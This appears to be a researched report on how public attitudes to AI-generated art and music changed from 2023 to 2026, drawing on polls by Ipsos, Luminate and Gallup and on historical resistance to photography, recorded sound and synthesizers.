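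Neither the letter's complaint nor conclusions about generative AI apply to every work in the sale. It included Charles Csuri's *Bspline Men* from 1966, which he made with a mathematical function, and a 1987 drawing by a program that Harold Cohen had developed himself. Collectors who bought these may have been interested in the history of computer art and not wanted a picture from Midjourney.

### Would people pay more for human work?

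None of these markets shows whether people will pay less for a work because AI made it, or how much less. The stock-image site charged one price for everything, and every lot at Christie's was different. Label experiments could measure this, but few involve real money. The 62% drop in a painting's price in one experiment was an estimate by people who did not have to buy it.

In the experiments by Abel and by Raj and colleagues, when people had to give something up to read a text, the AI label made no difference to how much they would give up. But the sums were tiny, and most people would think harder about the price of a novel or a concert ticket. A stronger test would ask people the most they would pay for a print, then draw a price at random and sell them the print at that price if it was no higher than their answer. People would have a reason to answer honestly, because a lower answer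 could lose them a print they wanted without making it cheaper.

In the November 2026 Russian poll, 37% of respondents said they would pay more for work made without AI. If only a third of them did so, about 12% of customers would pay extra. That could support some artists who advertise their work as human-made, but probably not everyone who now earns a living from illustration or music.

Video game sales may show whether people will pay ordinary prices for work that uses generative AI. Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, requires developers to disclose generative AI content on a game's page. *Arc Raiders*, a 2025 shooter whose page carries such a notice, sold millions of copies, so a game can disclose AI use and still sell well. But AI supplied only part of the game, and some buyers may not have read the notice. Comparing average sales of games with and without a notice would not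 show whether AI puts buyers off either, because developers with little money may be more likely to use AI and would probably sell fewer copies anyway.

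## Repeated measurements from 2023 to 2026

Few pollsters have tracked attitudes to AI art for long by asking similar people the same question, and nearly all the results are American. Americans now describe AI works in harsher words than they did in 2023, but the share who prefer human work has changed little. Interest in AI music fell during 2025 and had recovered by mid-2026. Adults under 30 have turned sharply against AI in general, but more teenagers under 18 are attracted than put off by knowing that AI made a song.

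### A steady preference for human work

The polling company Ipsos has asked Americans three times whether they would prefer "human-driven" or "AI-driven" content of various kinds. It first put the question to 1,109 adults in February 2023, according to EMARKETER's *Extent to Which US Adults Would Prefer AI-Generated vs. Human-Driven Content* (2023). The figures below for 2023 and 2025 come from McCormick (2025), in *Human Triumph*, and those for 2024 from Ipsos (2024):

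| Share who prefer human-driven content | February 2023 | April 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online news | 69% | 79% | 74% |
| Pictures for news stories | 69% | 77% | 75% |
| Marketing websites | 60% | 64% | 64% |

Ipsos' *People still largely prefer humans to create content, not AI* concludes that there "isn't much movement". EMARKETER's *Humans still win the content race* describes the same series as an increase since 2023, especially for films. Both descriptions are defensible, because the three shares rose by 4 to 6 points over the period but none has risen since April 2024. Ipsos gives each poll a margin of error of about 3.6 points, which makes the margin for a difference between two polls about 5 points (3.6 × √2). The whole increase could therefore be little more than noise.

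The preference for human-made art may even have weakened. In April 2024, 73% preferred that people make photos and illustrations "for artistic purposes". In July 2025 the share was about two in three, though the drop could be due to chance.

The combined share can stay the same while the strength of people's preferences changes. In 2024, 43% of respondents strongly preferred human-made artistic pictures and 29% somewhat preferred them. If half of the second group had since moved to a strong preference, the combined share would not have changed.

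Ipsos does not appear to have published a 2026 wave of this question. In July 2026, Ipsos (2026) repeated a related question from a year earlier about trust in humans and AI to do various jobs. For inventing new products and services, 53% trusted humans (up from 49%), 40% trusted humans using AI (up from 38%) and 18% trusted AI (down from 21%). These changes are also too small to count as a trend.

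### Harsher words

A second Ipsos series has moved much more. Each March since 2023, the company has told about 1,100 Americans that AI is being used to create art, books, news stories, films and more, and has asked them to choose up to three words for these works. ChatGPT drafted the list of words, and Ipsos had to ask it for some negative ones, according to Ipsos' *There's a negative trend in words we use to describe AI creations*. Ipsos (2026) published all four waves:

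| Word chosen | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Change in points, 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 14% | 21% | 30% | 33% | +19 |
| Not "real art" | 22% | 28% | 35% | 38% | +16 |
| Soulless | 14% | 17% | 15% | 23% | +9 |
| Controversial | 23% | 34% | 27% | 31% | +8 |
| Rip-off | 7% | 10% | 12% | 14% | +7 |
| Creative | 24% | 25% | 24% | 20% | −4 |
| Innovative | 26% | 22% | 21% | 19% | −7 |
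| Fascinating | 19% | 19% | 14% | 11% | −8 |
| Futuristic | 29% | 23% | 21% | 13% | −16 |

The full list has seven favourable words and seven unfavourable ones, counting "controversial" as unfavourable. In 2023, respondents chose 134 favourable words and 103 unfavourable ones per 100 people. In 2026, they chose 91 favourable and 164 unfavourable.

Part of this shift may reflect fading novelty rather than disapproval, since even people who love AI pictures may stop calling them "futuristic" once they are everywhere. But the favourable total still fell from 105 to 78 with "futuristic" excluded, and fading novelty cannot explain why more people chose "fake".

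The complaints have also changed. "Not real art" and "fake" rose mostly before 2025 and have since risen by only 3 points each, which is within the margin of error. "Soulless" hardly changed until 2025 and then rose by 8 points. That word comes closest to a complaint about authenticity, and its rise while the software was improving counts against the expectation that better quality will remove the objection.

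The words people use for AI-generated content have become much harsher, while preferences have stayed about the same. Most people already preferred human work in 2023, so that share had little room to grow. Someone who mildly preferred human pictures then may have since learned to call AI pictures fake. The words also cover news stories, where "fake" is a complaint about accuracy as much as about art.

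### Interest in AI music fell and then recovered

Luminate, an entertainment data company, has the best series on a single art form. Each wave of its online survey covers 2,000 Americans aged 13 and over, matched to the census by age, gender, ethnicity and region. In May 2025 it began asking people who had heard of generative AI whether knowing that AI had been used to produce music would make them more or less interested in it.

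Accounts of the first results disagree about dates. Michigan Public reported that net interest fell between May and November 2025. Luminate's *Consumer Survey Finds Increasing Discomfort With Generative AI in Music* (2026) instead reports a fall by September. The methodology published by Schomer (2026), in *Generative AI in Music, Film & TV*, resolves the disagreement, because September and November were separate waves with the same result:

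| Wave | Less interested | More interested | Net interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–16 May 2025 | – | – | −13 |
| 4–20 September 2025 | 44% | 24% | −20 |
| 21 November – 11 December 2025 | – | – | −20 |
| Published 24 July 2026 | 38% | 28% | −10 |

The last row comes from Interspace Music's *Luminate Study*, which gives the full breakdown of answers from 1,758 people: 26% were much less interested, 12% slightly less, 33% neither more nor less, 17% slightly more and 11% much more. The figures originally come from Luminate's *How U.S. Audiences Feel About Gen AI in Entertainment Content* (2026), which announced the report but doesn't give the interview dates.

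The 2026 question matches the earlier one in every respect that Luminate has described. Both come from the same survey. Each time, Luminate asked only people aware of generative AI about music they knew AI had helped to produce, and it defined net interest the same way. The number of people who qualified was also similar, at 1,697 in May 2025 and 1,752 in the November wave. Luminate has not published the full questionnaire, so the wording or order of the questions could have changed slightly.

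Sampling error is unlikely to account for the recovery. If we count each respondent as +1 (more interested), 0 or −1 (less interested), the standard deviation of the 2026 answers is:

√(0.28 + 0.38 − 0.10²) ≈ 0.81

A sample of 1,758 gives a standard error of 1.9 points, so the margin of error for a difference between two waves of this size is about 5 points, or somewhat more after weighting. The fall from −13 to −20 is only just outside that margin, and the later rise to −10 is well outside it. The difference between the first wave (−13) and the last (−10) is well inside it, so interest in AI music was about the same after more than a year.

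Because the indifferent share held steady, Schomer attributed the 2025 decline to people who moved from positive to negative. That may be right, but the totals would be the same if some people with positive views became indifferent while an equal number of indifferent people turned negative. Only interviews with the same people in each wave could show which happened.

The survey did not ask why people's views had changed. Schomer suggested to Michigan Public that musicians' campaigns against AI, tiredness with AI in daily life and worries about entry-level jobs might have put listeners off in 2025. None of these had obviously gone away by mid-2026, so they do not explain the recovery. New licensing deals between record companies and AI firms, or better songs, might explain it, but nobody has tested either.

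People have ranked particular uses of AI in roughly the same order even as overall attitudes shifted. In both May and November 2025, listeners minded AI instrumentals least and disliked AI voices and imitations of a human artist most. Luminate's *AI & Media* (2026) reports that discomfort is still greatest when AI generates everything or replaces a human performance.

### Adults under 30 turn against AI in general

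Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University asks whether AI does more harm than good. It is a question about AI as a whole, including chatbots, medicine and work, and says nothing directly about art. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of all adults who answered "more harm" was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Adults aged 18 to 29 followed a different course:

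| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults under 30 who say AI does more harm than good | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |

In 2023 young adults were 10 points less likely than the whole population to say that AI did more harm than good, but by 2026 they were 8 points more likely.

New members of the age group cannot have caused the increase. The group spans 12 birth years, and between 2024 and 2026 only two of these were replaced by younger ones. If the remaining ten had stayed at 27%, the share among the newcomers would have had to be:

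(12 × 47 − 10 × 27) / 2 = 147%

No share can exceed 100%, so many people who were already in the group must have changed their minds.

A Gallup survey of people aged 14 to 29, for the Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures, found a similar change in mood. Between 2025 and early 2026, the share who felt excited about AI fell from 36% to 22%, and the share who felt angry rose from 22% to 31%, according to Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026). Even daily users became less excited. Yet about half of respondents still used AI at least weekly, almost the same share as a year before. These results, like the Chinese painters' adoption of AI despite their objections, suggest that people's feelings about AI don't reliably predict what they will do.

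Worry about work is one plausible explanation. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year. Among all adults it rose less, from 73% to 79%.

Ipsos' questions about jobs show a slower change. In early 2023, 38% of Americans agreed that AI's potential benefits outweighed the potential job loss, compared with 40% in March 2026 (Ipsos, 2026). Disagreement rose from 43% to 52%, while "don't know" fell from 19% to 8%. Ipsos shortened the statement between the two surveys, which may have affected the answers. Still, the most natural reading is that people who had no opinion in 2023 have since formed one, usually a negative one.

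Attitudes elsewhere may have changed less. Ipsos also surveys 32 countries every year, and the Social Science Research Council's *The Ipsos AI Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that general attitudes to AI have changed little since a jump between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT arrived.

The American results also show that opinions of AI are only loosely related to opinions of AI art. Gallup recorded its most negative answers from young adults in May 2026, but two months later Luminate published its most favourable figure for AI music. A forecast about art based on Gallup's trend would have missed the recovery in attitudes to AI music.

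### Are younger people more opposed, or less?

De Rooij's meta-analysis of experiments published up to September 2024 found that older people reacted more negatively to AI labels on pictures. Pew's 2025 poll, which asked about an imagined painting and song, found that younger people reacted more negatively. In Gallup's polling, young adults are now the age group most hostile to AI in general.

Timing could explain some of this conflict. De Rooij's evidence ends in 2024, and until then the young adults Gallup surveyed were relatively relaxed about AI. Their views became more negative in 2025 and again in 2026. If researchers repeated the experiments today, they might find a smaller age difference or none.

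But time is not the whole explanation, because Luminate's polls on music agree with de Rooij on the oldest group. The generational figures for net interest in 2025 were:

| Generation | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gen Alpha and Gen Z (13 to late twenties) | −6 | −16 |
| Millennials | −1 | −7 |
| Gen X | −16 | −24 |
| Baby boomers | −34 | −38 |

The youngest group lost the most interest but was still far less negative than the baby boomers. In the 2026 report, people aged 55 and over were again the most negative about generative AI in music, films, television and games.

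Luminate asked about music people had not yet heard, while Pew asked them to imagine learning that a song they already liked was made by AI. Many older people may not want to seek out AI songs, but an older listener may see no reason to give up a song they already like, while a younger one may find it embarrassing. Stewart and Tanner (2026) report in *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z’s trust in AI* that some young people call AI content "fake and deeply uncool". They also cite a Pew result closer to the arts, in which 61% of adults under 30 expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, about 20 points more than among people aged 65 and over.

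"Young people" is itself too broad a category. Luminate's July 2026 report separated teenagers under 18 from people of 18 to 24, and net interest in AI music came out as follows:

| Age | Net interest in AI music, 2026 |
|---|---|
| 13–17 | +19 |
| 18–24 | −29 |
| 25–34 | −3 |
| 35–44 | −3 |

A gap of 48 points between neighbouring age groups is very large, and for AI-scripted films and television the gap was 58 points. But the groups are small. Teenagers aged 13 to 17 make up roughly 7% of Americans over 12, so about 130 of them probably answered, which gives their figure a margin of error of about 14 points. Their interest is probably positive, but it could be close to zero or above 30.

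Earlier evidence makes the teenagers' answers more believable. In Luminate's 2025 music report, 37% of teenagers had no problem with AI-written lyrics, and teenagers and Millennials were the most comfortable groups (Music Business Worldwide, *US consumers are ‘more wary than willing’ to engage with AI*).

We can also combine the new groups to compare them with the old ones. If each year of age counts equally, and people of 25 to 29 answered like everyone from 25 to 34, net interest among those aged 13 to 29 was:

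(5 × 19 + 7 × −29 + 5 × −3) / 17 ≈ −7

This is close to the −6 in May 2025 and well above the −16 in November 2025. The dramatic split may therefore have existed all along, hidden by the average.

Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski noted that the oldest members of Gen Z are the angriest about AI, and he thinks poor prospects for entry-level workers may be the reason. The score of −29 among people aged 18 to 24 would fit that explanation, since many of them are looking for a first job. The −3 among people aged 25 to 34 fits less well, because that group includes the oldest members of Gen Z. Either their anger at AI does not extend to songs, or something other than work is putting off people aged 18 to 24.

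Polls on advertising are also inconsistent. An EMARKETER survey in April 2025 found that 49.5% of Gen Z and 57.3% of Millennials liked an advertisement more if they knew AI had made it. A year later, young adults were the age group most critical of AI advertising in Gallup's survey. The surveys asked different questions, so the contrast does not show a trend.

### Growing older, living through events, or being born later

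The 13-year-olds who like AI songs will still like them at 25 if the age difference is a cohort effect, but probably not if it is an age effect. A period effect would normally shift attitudes at all ages together, although events can also affect one age group more than others, judging by the Gallup figures.

Repeated polls alone cannot fully separate the three, because any two of them determine the third:

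age = year of interview − year of birth

In one hypothetical account, objection to AI art rises by one point with each year of a person's age, and nothing else matters. In another, ageing has no effect, but objection falls by one point with each later birth year and events raise it by one point each calendar year. Because age is calendar year minus birth year, both accounts predict the same answer for every person in every year. Their predictions would differ only if those events stopped in the future, because each person's objection would then stop rising in the second account but not in the first.

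The difference matters greatly for generational replacement, in which younger people take the place of older ones in the population. Suppose a population has three age groups of equal size, and 30% of people aged 18–37, 45% of those aged 38–57 and 60% of those aged 58–77 object to AI art. Overall, 45% object. Twenty years later, the oldest group has gone, the other two have each moved up an age bracket, and a new group has entered the youngest bracket.

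Under a cohort effect, the two surviving groups keep their views. If the newcomers resemble today's youngest adults, the share who object in 2046 is:

(30 + 30 + 45) / 3 = 35%

Under an age effect, each group takes on the views typical of its new age bracket, so the shares remain 30%, 45% and 60% and the total remains 45%.

A period effect that moves all the groups equally cannot create a gap between them, but it can raise the share in every group. Suppose the gap is an age effect and a wave of layoffs has temporarily added 10 percentage points to each group's share. When the effect of the layoffs fades, the shares fall to 20%, 35% and 50%, and the overall share falls to 35%.

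The last column below applies the same reasoning to the opposite starting point, in which 60% of the youngest group and 30% of the oldest object:

| Explanation | Share who object in 2046 if older people object more today | Share who object in 2046 if younger people object more today |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort effect | 35% | 55% |
| Age effect | 45% | 45% |
| Age effect plus a 10-point period effect that fades | 35% | 35% |

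Generational replacement reduces resistance only in the top left cell of the table. If Pew's pattern holds and reflects a cohort effect, resistance will grow as the older generations die. A forecast can also turn out right for the wrong reason, since a cohort effect and a fading period effect can both lead to an overall share of 35%. To tell them apart, a pollster in 2046 would have to look at the age groups, where the shares would be 30%, 30% and 45% under a cohort effect and 20%, 35% and 50% under a fading period effect.

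In this example, generational replacement changes the total by half a point a year. Luminate's net interest moved by 10 points between its last wave of 2025 and its 2026 report, and the share of young adults who see more harm in AI rose by 20 points in two years. Generational replacement is too slow to have produced the changes measured so far, whatever its eventual effect.

### Longer series and the same people

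All these series are short. Ipsos has four readings of its words over three years and three of its preference question over two and a half. Luminate has four readings, all from 2025 and 2026. With so few readings, one unusual wave can look like a turning point, and the first reports on Luminate's data, which described a decline among the young, already need correcting. The works people picture when they answer have also changed.

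There is no comparable series for the label effect. Raj and colleagues finished their experiments in June 2024, and no one appears to have repeated a label experiment every year with the same works.

A better design would start with a random sample that includes teenagers, interview the same people every year and add a fresh sample each time. Re-interviewing people would show who had changed their minds, as the Finnish survey did over a one-year period before ChatGPT's release. The fresh samples would show whether the repeated interviews had themselves changed people, and would replace those who dropped out. The questions would have to stay the same each year and cover particular art forms as well as AI in general.

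Each wave should also contain a label experiment. Half the pictures, songs and stories in it should stay the same every year, so that any change in the label effect comes from the audience. The other half should be new, to reflect what the software can currently do.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose the label effect fell by half, from 0.24 to 0.12. With *N* people in each wave, divided equally between the two labels, the standard error of the change would be about √(8/*N*). For an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.12 at the usual level of significance, the standard error must be no more than 0.12 / 2.8, so:

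*N* ≈ 8 / (0.12 / 2.8)² ≈ 4,400

That number is for the whole population. To find out whether the effect had halved among teenagers, researchers would need about 4,400 teenagers in each wave.

Five years of such data would show whether the teenagers of 2026 lose interest in AI songs in their twenties. If they did, and the next teenagers were as keen as they had been, an age effect would be the most likely explanation. If they stayed interested, a cohort effect would be more plausible. Comparing generations over whole lifetimes would take decades. Even then, researchers would need an independent reason to attribute some of the change to particular events, because a person's age would still equal the survey year minus their birth year.

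## What happened with photography, recorded music and synthesizers

Surveys of attitudes to AI art cover only a few years, so people often look to older technologies to predict how the dispute will end. Critics once warned that photography would corrupt art and that recordings would rob music of its soul, but few people worry about either now. The computer scientist Aaron Hertzmann (2022), in *When Machines Change Art*, argues that new art-making machines have met similar complaints for centuries and that none has killed art. *Advances in Art* (2026) calls the pattern "remarkably consistent". De Rooij told Dolan that resistance to AI may be transitional, as it was with photography.

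The history supports part of this argument, since audiences accepted photography, recorded sound and synthesizers. But recorded sound put most American cinema musicians out of work, and part of the dispute over recordings ended only when companies had to pay composers.

### Photography

Louis Daguerre's photographic process became public in 1839. The French painter Paul Delaroche praised it in a statement that the scientist François Arago quoted in his report to French legislators that year. Popular histories, however, describe painters despairing at once. According to Behavioral Scientist, the English painter J. M. W. Turner declared the end of art when he saw an early photograph, and Hertzmann attributes the same reaction to Delaroche.

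The best-known attack came 20 years later, when the poet Charles Baudelaire reviewed the Paris Salon of 1859. He warned that if photography took over some of art's functions, it would soon supplant or corrupt art altogether, helped by "the stupidity of the multitude". He was content for travellers and scientists to use it for keeping records. He was concerned about imagination and public taste, and said little about painters' incomes.

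Other critics objected that a machine did the work. Hertzmann's earlier article *Can Computers Create Art?* (2018) describes this as the main reason many people at first denied that photographs were art. Menick jokes in *An Air of Vengeance* that even Eadweard Muybridge's horse could take a photograph, because the photographer had set up his cameras so that a galloping horse triggered the shutters.

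Photography took over much of portrait painters' work, but many of them converted their studios to photography. Some painters of miniatures, the tiny portraits that people wore in brooches, had switched by 1841. They could switch because a portrait photographer still needed a studio, customers and some skill at posing them. Menick warns that the history of particular genres is more chaotic than the usual story of a machine replacing a craft.

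From about 1885, a movement called Pictorialism tried to win recognition for photography by imitating painting, including the hazy effects that painters had adopted partly to get away from photographic realism. In Hertzmann's account, photographers stopped imitating painting in the early twentieth century, after modern art had made realism less important and major institutions had recognised photography.

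New York's Museum of Modern Art created its photography department on 31 December 1940. *The Work of Art in an Age of Mechanical Generation* (2021) treats this as photography's official entry into the cultural mainstream, about a century after its invention. However, the museum had opened only in 1929, and the date does not show when other museums accepted photographs. The public had taken up photography earlier, and by the end of the nineteenth century photographs were cheap and plentiful.

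*Can Computers Create Art?* attributes the end of the dispute to nearly a century of equipment improving and artists learning to express themselves with it.

### Sousa's campaign against recordings

In *The Menace of Mechanical Music* (1906), the American bandleader John Philip Sousa attacked phonographs and player pianos, which play themselves. He argued that children who could hear music without practising would stop practising, so amateurs would disappear and their teachers would lose their livelihoods. He thought machines could reproduce notes but had no soul. Recording companies were selling his marches without paying him, and he admitted that personal interest partly swayed him.

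In *John Philip Sousa and "The Menace of Mechanical Music"*, the music historian Patrick Warfield (2009) explains Sousa's essay as part of a campaign for a new copyright law. In June 1906 Sousa had asked Congress to give composers control over recordings of their music. He had reason to doubt that legal and ethical arguments would be enough, because they had not stopped American companies from performing the English composer Arthur Sullivan's operettas without paying him. Sousa himself had conducted for one of those companies. So at the hearings he added the argument about amateurs, which might win public sympathy.

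Sousa also relied on amateurs for income, since people who played his marches at home bought the sheet music and often went on to buy tickets for his concerts. Warfield thinks Sousa's concern for amateur music may have been sincere, but that he wrote the essay mainly for financial reasons.

Sousa's opponents noted that he predicted the end of amateur music but asked only for royalties, which would not take phonographs out of people's homes. They also pointed out that his band had released several hundred recordings by 1905. Sousa replied that he took no personal part in making them, though he had to admit that he directed the band. Many journalists doubted that home music was declining, and some expected recordings to teach people to sing. A vice president of the Columbia Phonograph Company wrote that if mediocre pianists did disappear, families would at least no longer have to listen to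 scales.

Congress granted composers a royalty on recordings in 1909, at two cents a copy. The law addressed Sousa's complaint about payment but not his concerns about amateur musicians and the soul of music. Licensing deals between record companies and AI firms could similarly satisfy the owners of the music while listeners continue to object to how the new songs are made.

### Cinema musicians and "canned music"

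Silent films created many jobs for musicians. By the mid-1920s they had increased the number of musicians working in American theatres tenfold, as Leiter (1953) recounts in *The Musicians and Petrillo*. Cinema players made up about a fifth of the American Federation of Musicians, the main union. In 1926 Warner Brothers introduced the Vitaphone, which synchronised a disc of recorded music with the film. Leiter gives these figures for what followed:

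| Year | Musicians employed in American cinemas | Their combined weekly wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1926 | 22,000 | – |
| 1929 | Over 19,000 | Almost $1 million |
| 1930 | Fewer than 14,000 | Less than $700,000 |
| Later years | About 5,000 | – |

Cinema owners had a strong financial reason to switch. An orchestra of 15 players at $60 a week cost:

15 × $60 × 52 = $46,800 a year

Sound equipment for a large cinema cost at most $15,000. Leaving aside the cost of running it, the equipment paid for itself in:

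$15,000 / $46,800 × 52 ≈ 17 weeks

In August 1931 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that 9,885 cinema musicians, about half the total, had lost their jobs within two years, according to *The Birth of the Talkies*. The musicians' union, the AFM, says in its own history that about 22,000 lost their jobs, but that is the number employed in 1926, and Leiter's figures show that several thousand kept their jobs. Sound films caused only part of the hardship, because the Depression made matters worse. But the films created only about 200 jobs for studio musicians, and in 1929 there were 20 applicants for every vacancy in a symphony orchestra.

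Musicians resisted for about ten years. In 1927, players in St Louis struck twice and won seven weeks' full pay without having to play, according to Allegro's *Music History* (2010), which draws on the historian Robin Kelley's work. Strikes in other cities the following year did not stop the layoffs. Some local branches wanted musicians to refuse to record for films. The union's president, Joseph Weber, opposed this because he thought nobody could block a technology permanently and feared that studios would hire his best members away from the union.

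Weber tried to change public opinion instead. In late 1929 the union placed an advertisement in about 600 newspapers that showed a robot plucking a harp while a muse wept and a dog howled, according to Time's *Music*. Other advertisements, collected in Smithsonian's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots*, showed the robot feeding instruments into a meat grinder and failing to soothe a baby. The union argued that recorded music debased art, drawing on Sousa's idea that a machine has no soul, and deliberately avoided presenting the dispute as one of workers against machines. The campaign did not keep orchestras in cinemas, and people today repeat its complaint when they call AI works "soulless".

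In 1930 the union also founded the Music Defense League, which anyone could join by signing a newspaper coupon. More than three million coupons came back, and the campaign cost nearly $1 million over two years. Leiter thinks the campaign may have slightly slowed the loss of jobs. In 1931 Weber predicted that the public would tire of mechanical music and "want the real thing".

Contrary to his hopes, weekly cinema attendance rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930, according to Allegro. Yet when a New York newspaper asked six people whether they would like the orchestras back, five said yes. Six people are too few to represent the public, but the three million coupons also suggest that many people wanted the orchestras back. People could prefer live music and still buy tickets for films without it, and cinema owners responded to ticket sales.

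Sound films also offered speech, which may have attracted audiences whatever they thought of the music, so the attendance figures do not show that people preferred recorded music to live music. As more cinemas converted to sound, people who missed the orchestra had fewer places to hear one. Audiences might similarly accept AI music in a film because they want to see the film and there is no version without the AI music.

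New York musicians kept up pickets and a boycott until 8 July 1937, but won nothing from the cinemas. They stopped because the national union would not support them and their branch could no longer afford the strike. The historian James Kraft, quoted in H-Soz-Kult's *A New Sound of Music*, concludes that the sound revolution brought fame and fortune to some musicians but dislocation and lost opportunity to most. British musicians were even less confident that they could resist. According to Izod in *Screen Tests*, their union's journal said in 1925, three years before sound films reached Britain, that no organisation could stand against public taste.

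James Petrillo, who led the union's Chicago branch and later the whole federation, made a different argument. From 1929 he maintained that musicians were unlike other workers who lost their jobs to machines, because musicians made the recordings that replaced them. He repeated this to a Senate committee in 1943, during a strike against recording, and spoke of a musician who "makes a machine that destroys himself" (testimony printed by the broadcasters' association, NAB, 1943). The strike ended in 1944, after record companies agreed to pay royalties into a union fund that hired musicians for free concerts. Petrillo won some compensation by withholding work that the companies needed, whereas Weber's appeal to taste had failed.

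### The synthesizer ban

In January 1982 the American singer Barry Manilow toured Britain with synthesizers in place of orchestral players. On 23 May the Central London Branch of the Musicians' Union passed a motion to ban synthesizers, drum machines and any device "capable of recreating the sounds of conventional musical instruments". Its members worried especially about West End theatres, where they imagined technicians filling the orchestra pits, according to MusicRadar's *The union passed a motion to ban the use of synths*.

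The motion never became official policy, according to *The UK Musicians Union tried to ban synths 40 years ago today* (Duxson, 2022), and the union's executive committee passed a "much more nuanced resolution" that November. Hertzmann and Behavioral Scientist nevertheless state that the union banned synthesizers. MusicRadar also describes the committee's resolution as a ban, but found no case of anyone enforcing it. Duxson and MusicRadar both say that the union lifted a ban in the late 1990s, which is hard to reconcile with Duxson's statement that the motion was never official policy.

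The dispute was more among musicians than between musicians and the public. Many synthesizer players belonged to the union, and some of them founded a short-lived Union of Sound Synthesists in response. Parts of the music press called the branch's members "loonies".

There was probably no formal ban, so there is no clear date when it ended. The union changed its attitude during the 1980s and began to admit DJs and producers, according to Tribune's *You Shouldn’t have to Do It Yourself* (2019), though MusicRadar says that DJs could not join until 1997. University of Stirling Archives (2020), which hold the union's records, include a 1992 leaflet entitled "The MU can help you break out of your bedroom". The title suggests that the union was by then recruiting people who made music at home. A union can stop opposing a technology once the people who use it pay membership fees. Associations of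 illustrators may eventually have to decide whether to admit people who work with AI.

Some musicians still objected long after synthesizers had become ordinary. In 2013 the film composer Carl Davis complained that synthesized soundtracks lacked "the heart" of symphonic music. Some orchestral players now earn money by recording the sound libraries that let composers work without an orchestra. This is the same problem Petrillo faced, except that these musicians have agreed to it and are paid. Neither article gives the number of players who lost work to synthesizers, so this case is much weaker evidence about jobs than the case of the cinemas.

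### Forgeries and Milli Vanilli

People who accept new tools can still care a great deal about who did the work. In the late 1930s a Rotterdam museum acquired *The Supper at Emmaus* as a masterpiece by Johannes Vermeer, the seventeenth-century Dutch painter. After the war Han van Meegeren was arrested for selling another supposed Vermeer to the Nazi leader Hermann Göring, and confessed that he had painted both. The Rotterdam picture looked the same as before, but in the eighty years since, hardly anyone has called it a masterpiece.

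Pop music had a similar scandal in 1990, when the producer of the duo Milli Vanilli admitted that other people had sung on their records. The duo had already won the Grammy award for best new artist, and the organisers took it back within days. A legal settlement later entitled American buyers to partial refunds. The recordings had not changed and the voices on them were human, so fans who felt cheated were objecting to false credit rather than to the use of a machine.

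Lying explains much of the reaction in both cases, but not all of it. In Ellen Winner's experiment, people also devalued an assistant's honest copy, though less than a forger's. Forgery and false credit are therefore good precedents for AI work that someone passes off as human, but weaker ones for AI work that is honestly labelled. The Velvet Sundown, for example, resembled Milli Vanilli much less once its Spotify page described it as a synthetic project.

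These cases also show that people can come to accept a technique they once resisted and still object to false credit. Audiences today accept recorded sound and electronic instruments, but a singer who secretly lets someone else do the singing still risks a scandal. Audiences could likewise come to generally accept AI software in art but stay angry at people who hide their use of it.

### Where AI differs

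The older technologies left a person in charge of at least part of the work. A photographer chose the subject and the moment, an orchestra played the music for a sound film, and somebody had to play or program a synthesizer. An AI generator can turn one sentence into a finished song. *The Work of Art in an Age of Mechanical Generation* argued in 2021 that a system able to respond to language could make art to order and remove the need for an artist between the software and the buyer. Art Basel, which runs art fairs, calls AI a much more fundamental challenge than photography for a similar reason. Although *Advances in Art* finds the historical pattern consistent, it also says that AI unsettles the criteria by which people recognise art.

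Hertzmann denies that anything fundamental has changed. He regards image generators as software that artists use and expects them to develop into new media once people tire of imitating old ones. He wrote this in December 2022, before software could turn a short written request into a polished song with vocals. His description still fits Paul Freeman's collages in Calgary reasonably well, since they involved many trials and corrections by hand, but it fits a song made from a single request much less well.

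Supporters of the comparison can reply that critics in the nineteenth century also thought the camera did everything. Viewers later learned to see the photographer's choices, and viewers of AI art might learn to see the choices behind a prompt. But they could do so only if someone had made enough choices to notice. Photography's precedent is therefore more encouraging for AI-assisted work than for AI-generated art.

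The other main difference is that AI companies trained their models on pictures and songs by many of the people who now object. Photography disrupted portrait painting by being faster and cheaper, but Milwaukee Independent notes that it "did not develop by feeding off the creative work of others". This is a strong objection to comparing AI with photography, but a weaker one to comparing it with recorded music, because Sousa made a similar complaint about companies that bought one copy of his music and sold a thousand recordings of it. S. T. Cameron, who represented a phonograph company, answered that the purchase entitled it to do so.

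Musicians eventually obtained payments, but artists would find it harder to use the same methods against AI firms. A record company knows whose music it is selling and can count the copies, while an AI picture may draw on millions of works. Musicians could also refuse to make new recordings, which the companies needed. An illustrator whose pictures are already in the training data has much less to withhold. The history of recording suggests that payment can settle a dispute over use, but it doesn't show that artists can make AI firms pay.

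### Choosing only the winners

Photography, sound films and synthesizers are familiar because they succeeded. Suppose artists and critics had attacked 20 new technologies, of which eight were accepted and 12 disappeared. The acceptance rate would be 40%, but a writer who knew only about those eight would conclude that resistance always fades.

Hertzmann admits that his argument may suffer from this bias. He answers that technologies with little artistic value fade away, citing Smell-o-Vision, which released scents during films, and 3D cinema, which never attracted enough viewers despite a strong push from studios. He also cites autotune, software that corrects a singer's pitch, but this is a poor example because pop singers still use it widely. More seriously, his answer makes the argument impossible to refute, because any technology that survives counts as proof that its critics were wrong,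 while any that fails is dismissed as a gimmick. A fair test would start from a list of all the technologies that met serious resistance, whether or not they lasted.

Writers may also choose the stories that make objectors look most foolish. The stories of Delaroche's despair and the national synthesizer ban are both doubtful, and both exaggerate the resistance. The objections of Baudelaire, Sousa and the musicians' unions are well documented, but they may not have been typical of audiences. Nobody tested in 1859 whether viewers liked a picture less when they believed a camera had made it, so there is no historical measurement to compare with today's label effect.

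The speed of acceptance also varied too much across these cases to provide a forecast for AI. Sound films greatly enlarged the cinema audience within four years, while the argument over photography's status lasted nearly a century. AI image generators have been in wide use for four years, and polls still show far more Americans put off by AI art than attracted to it. Acceptance would have come by now at the pace of sound film, but it would barely have had time to begin at the pace of photography.

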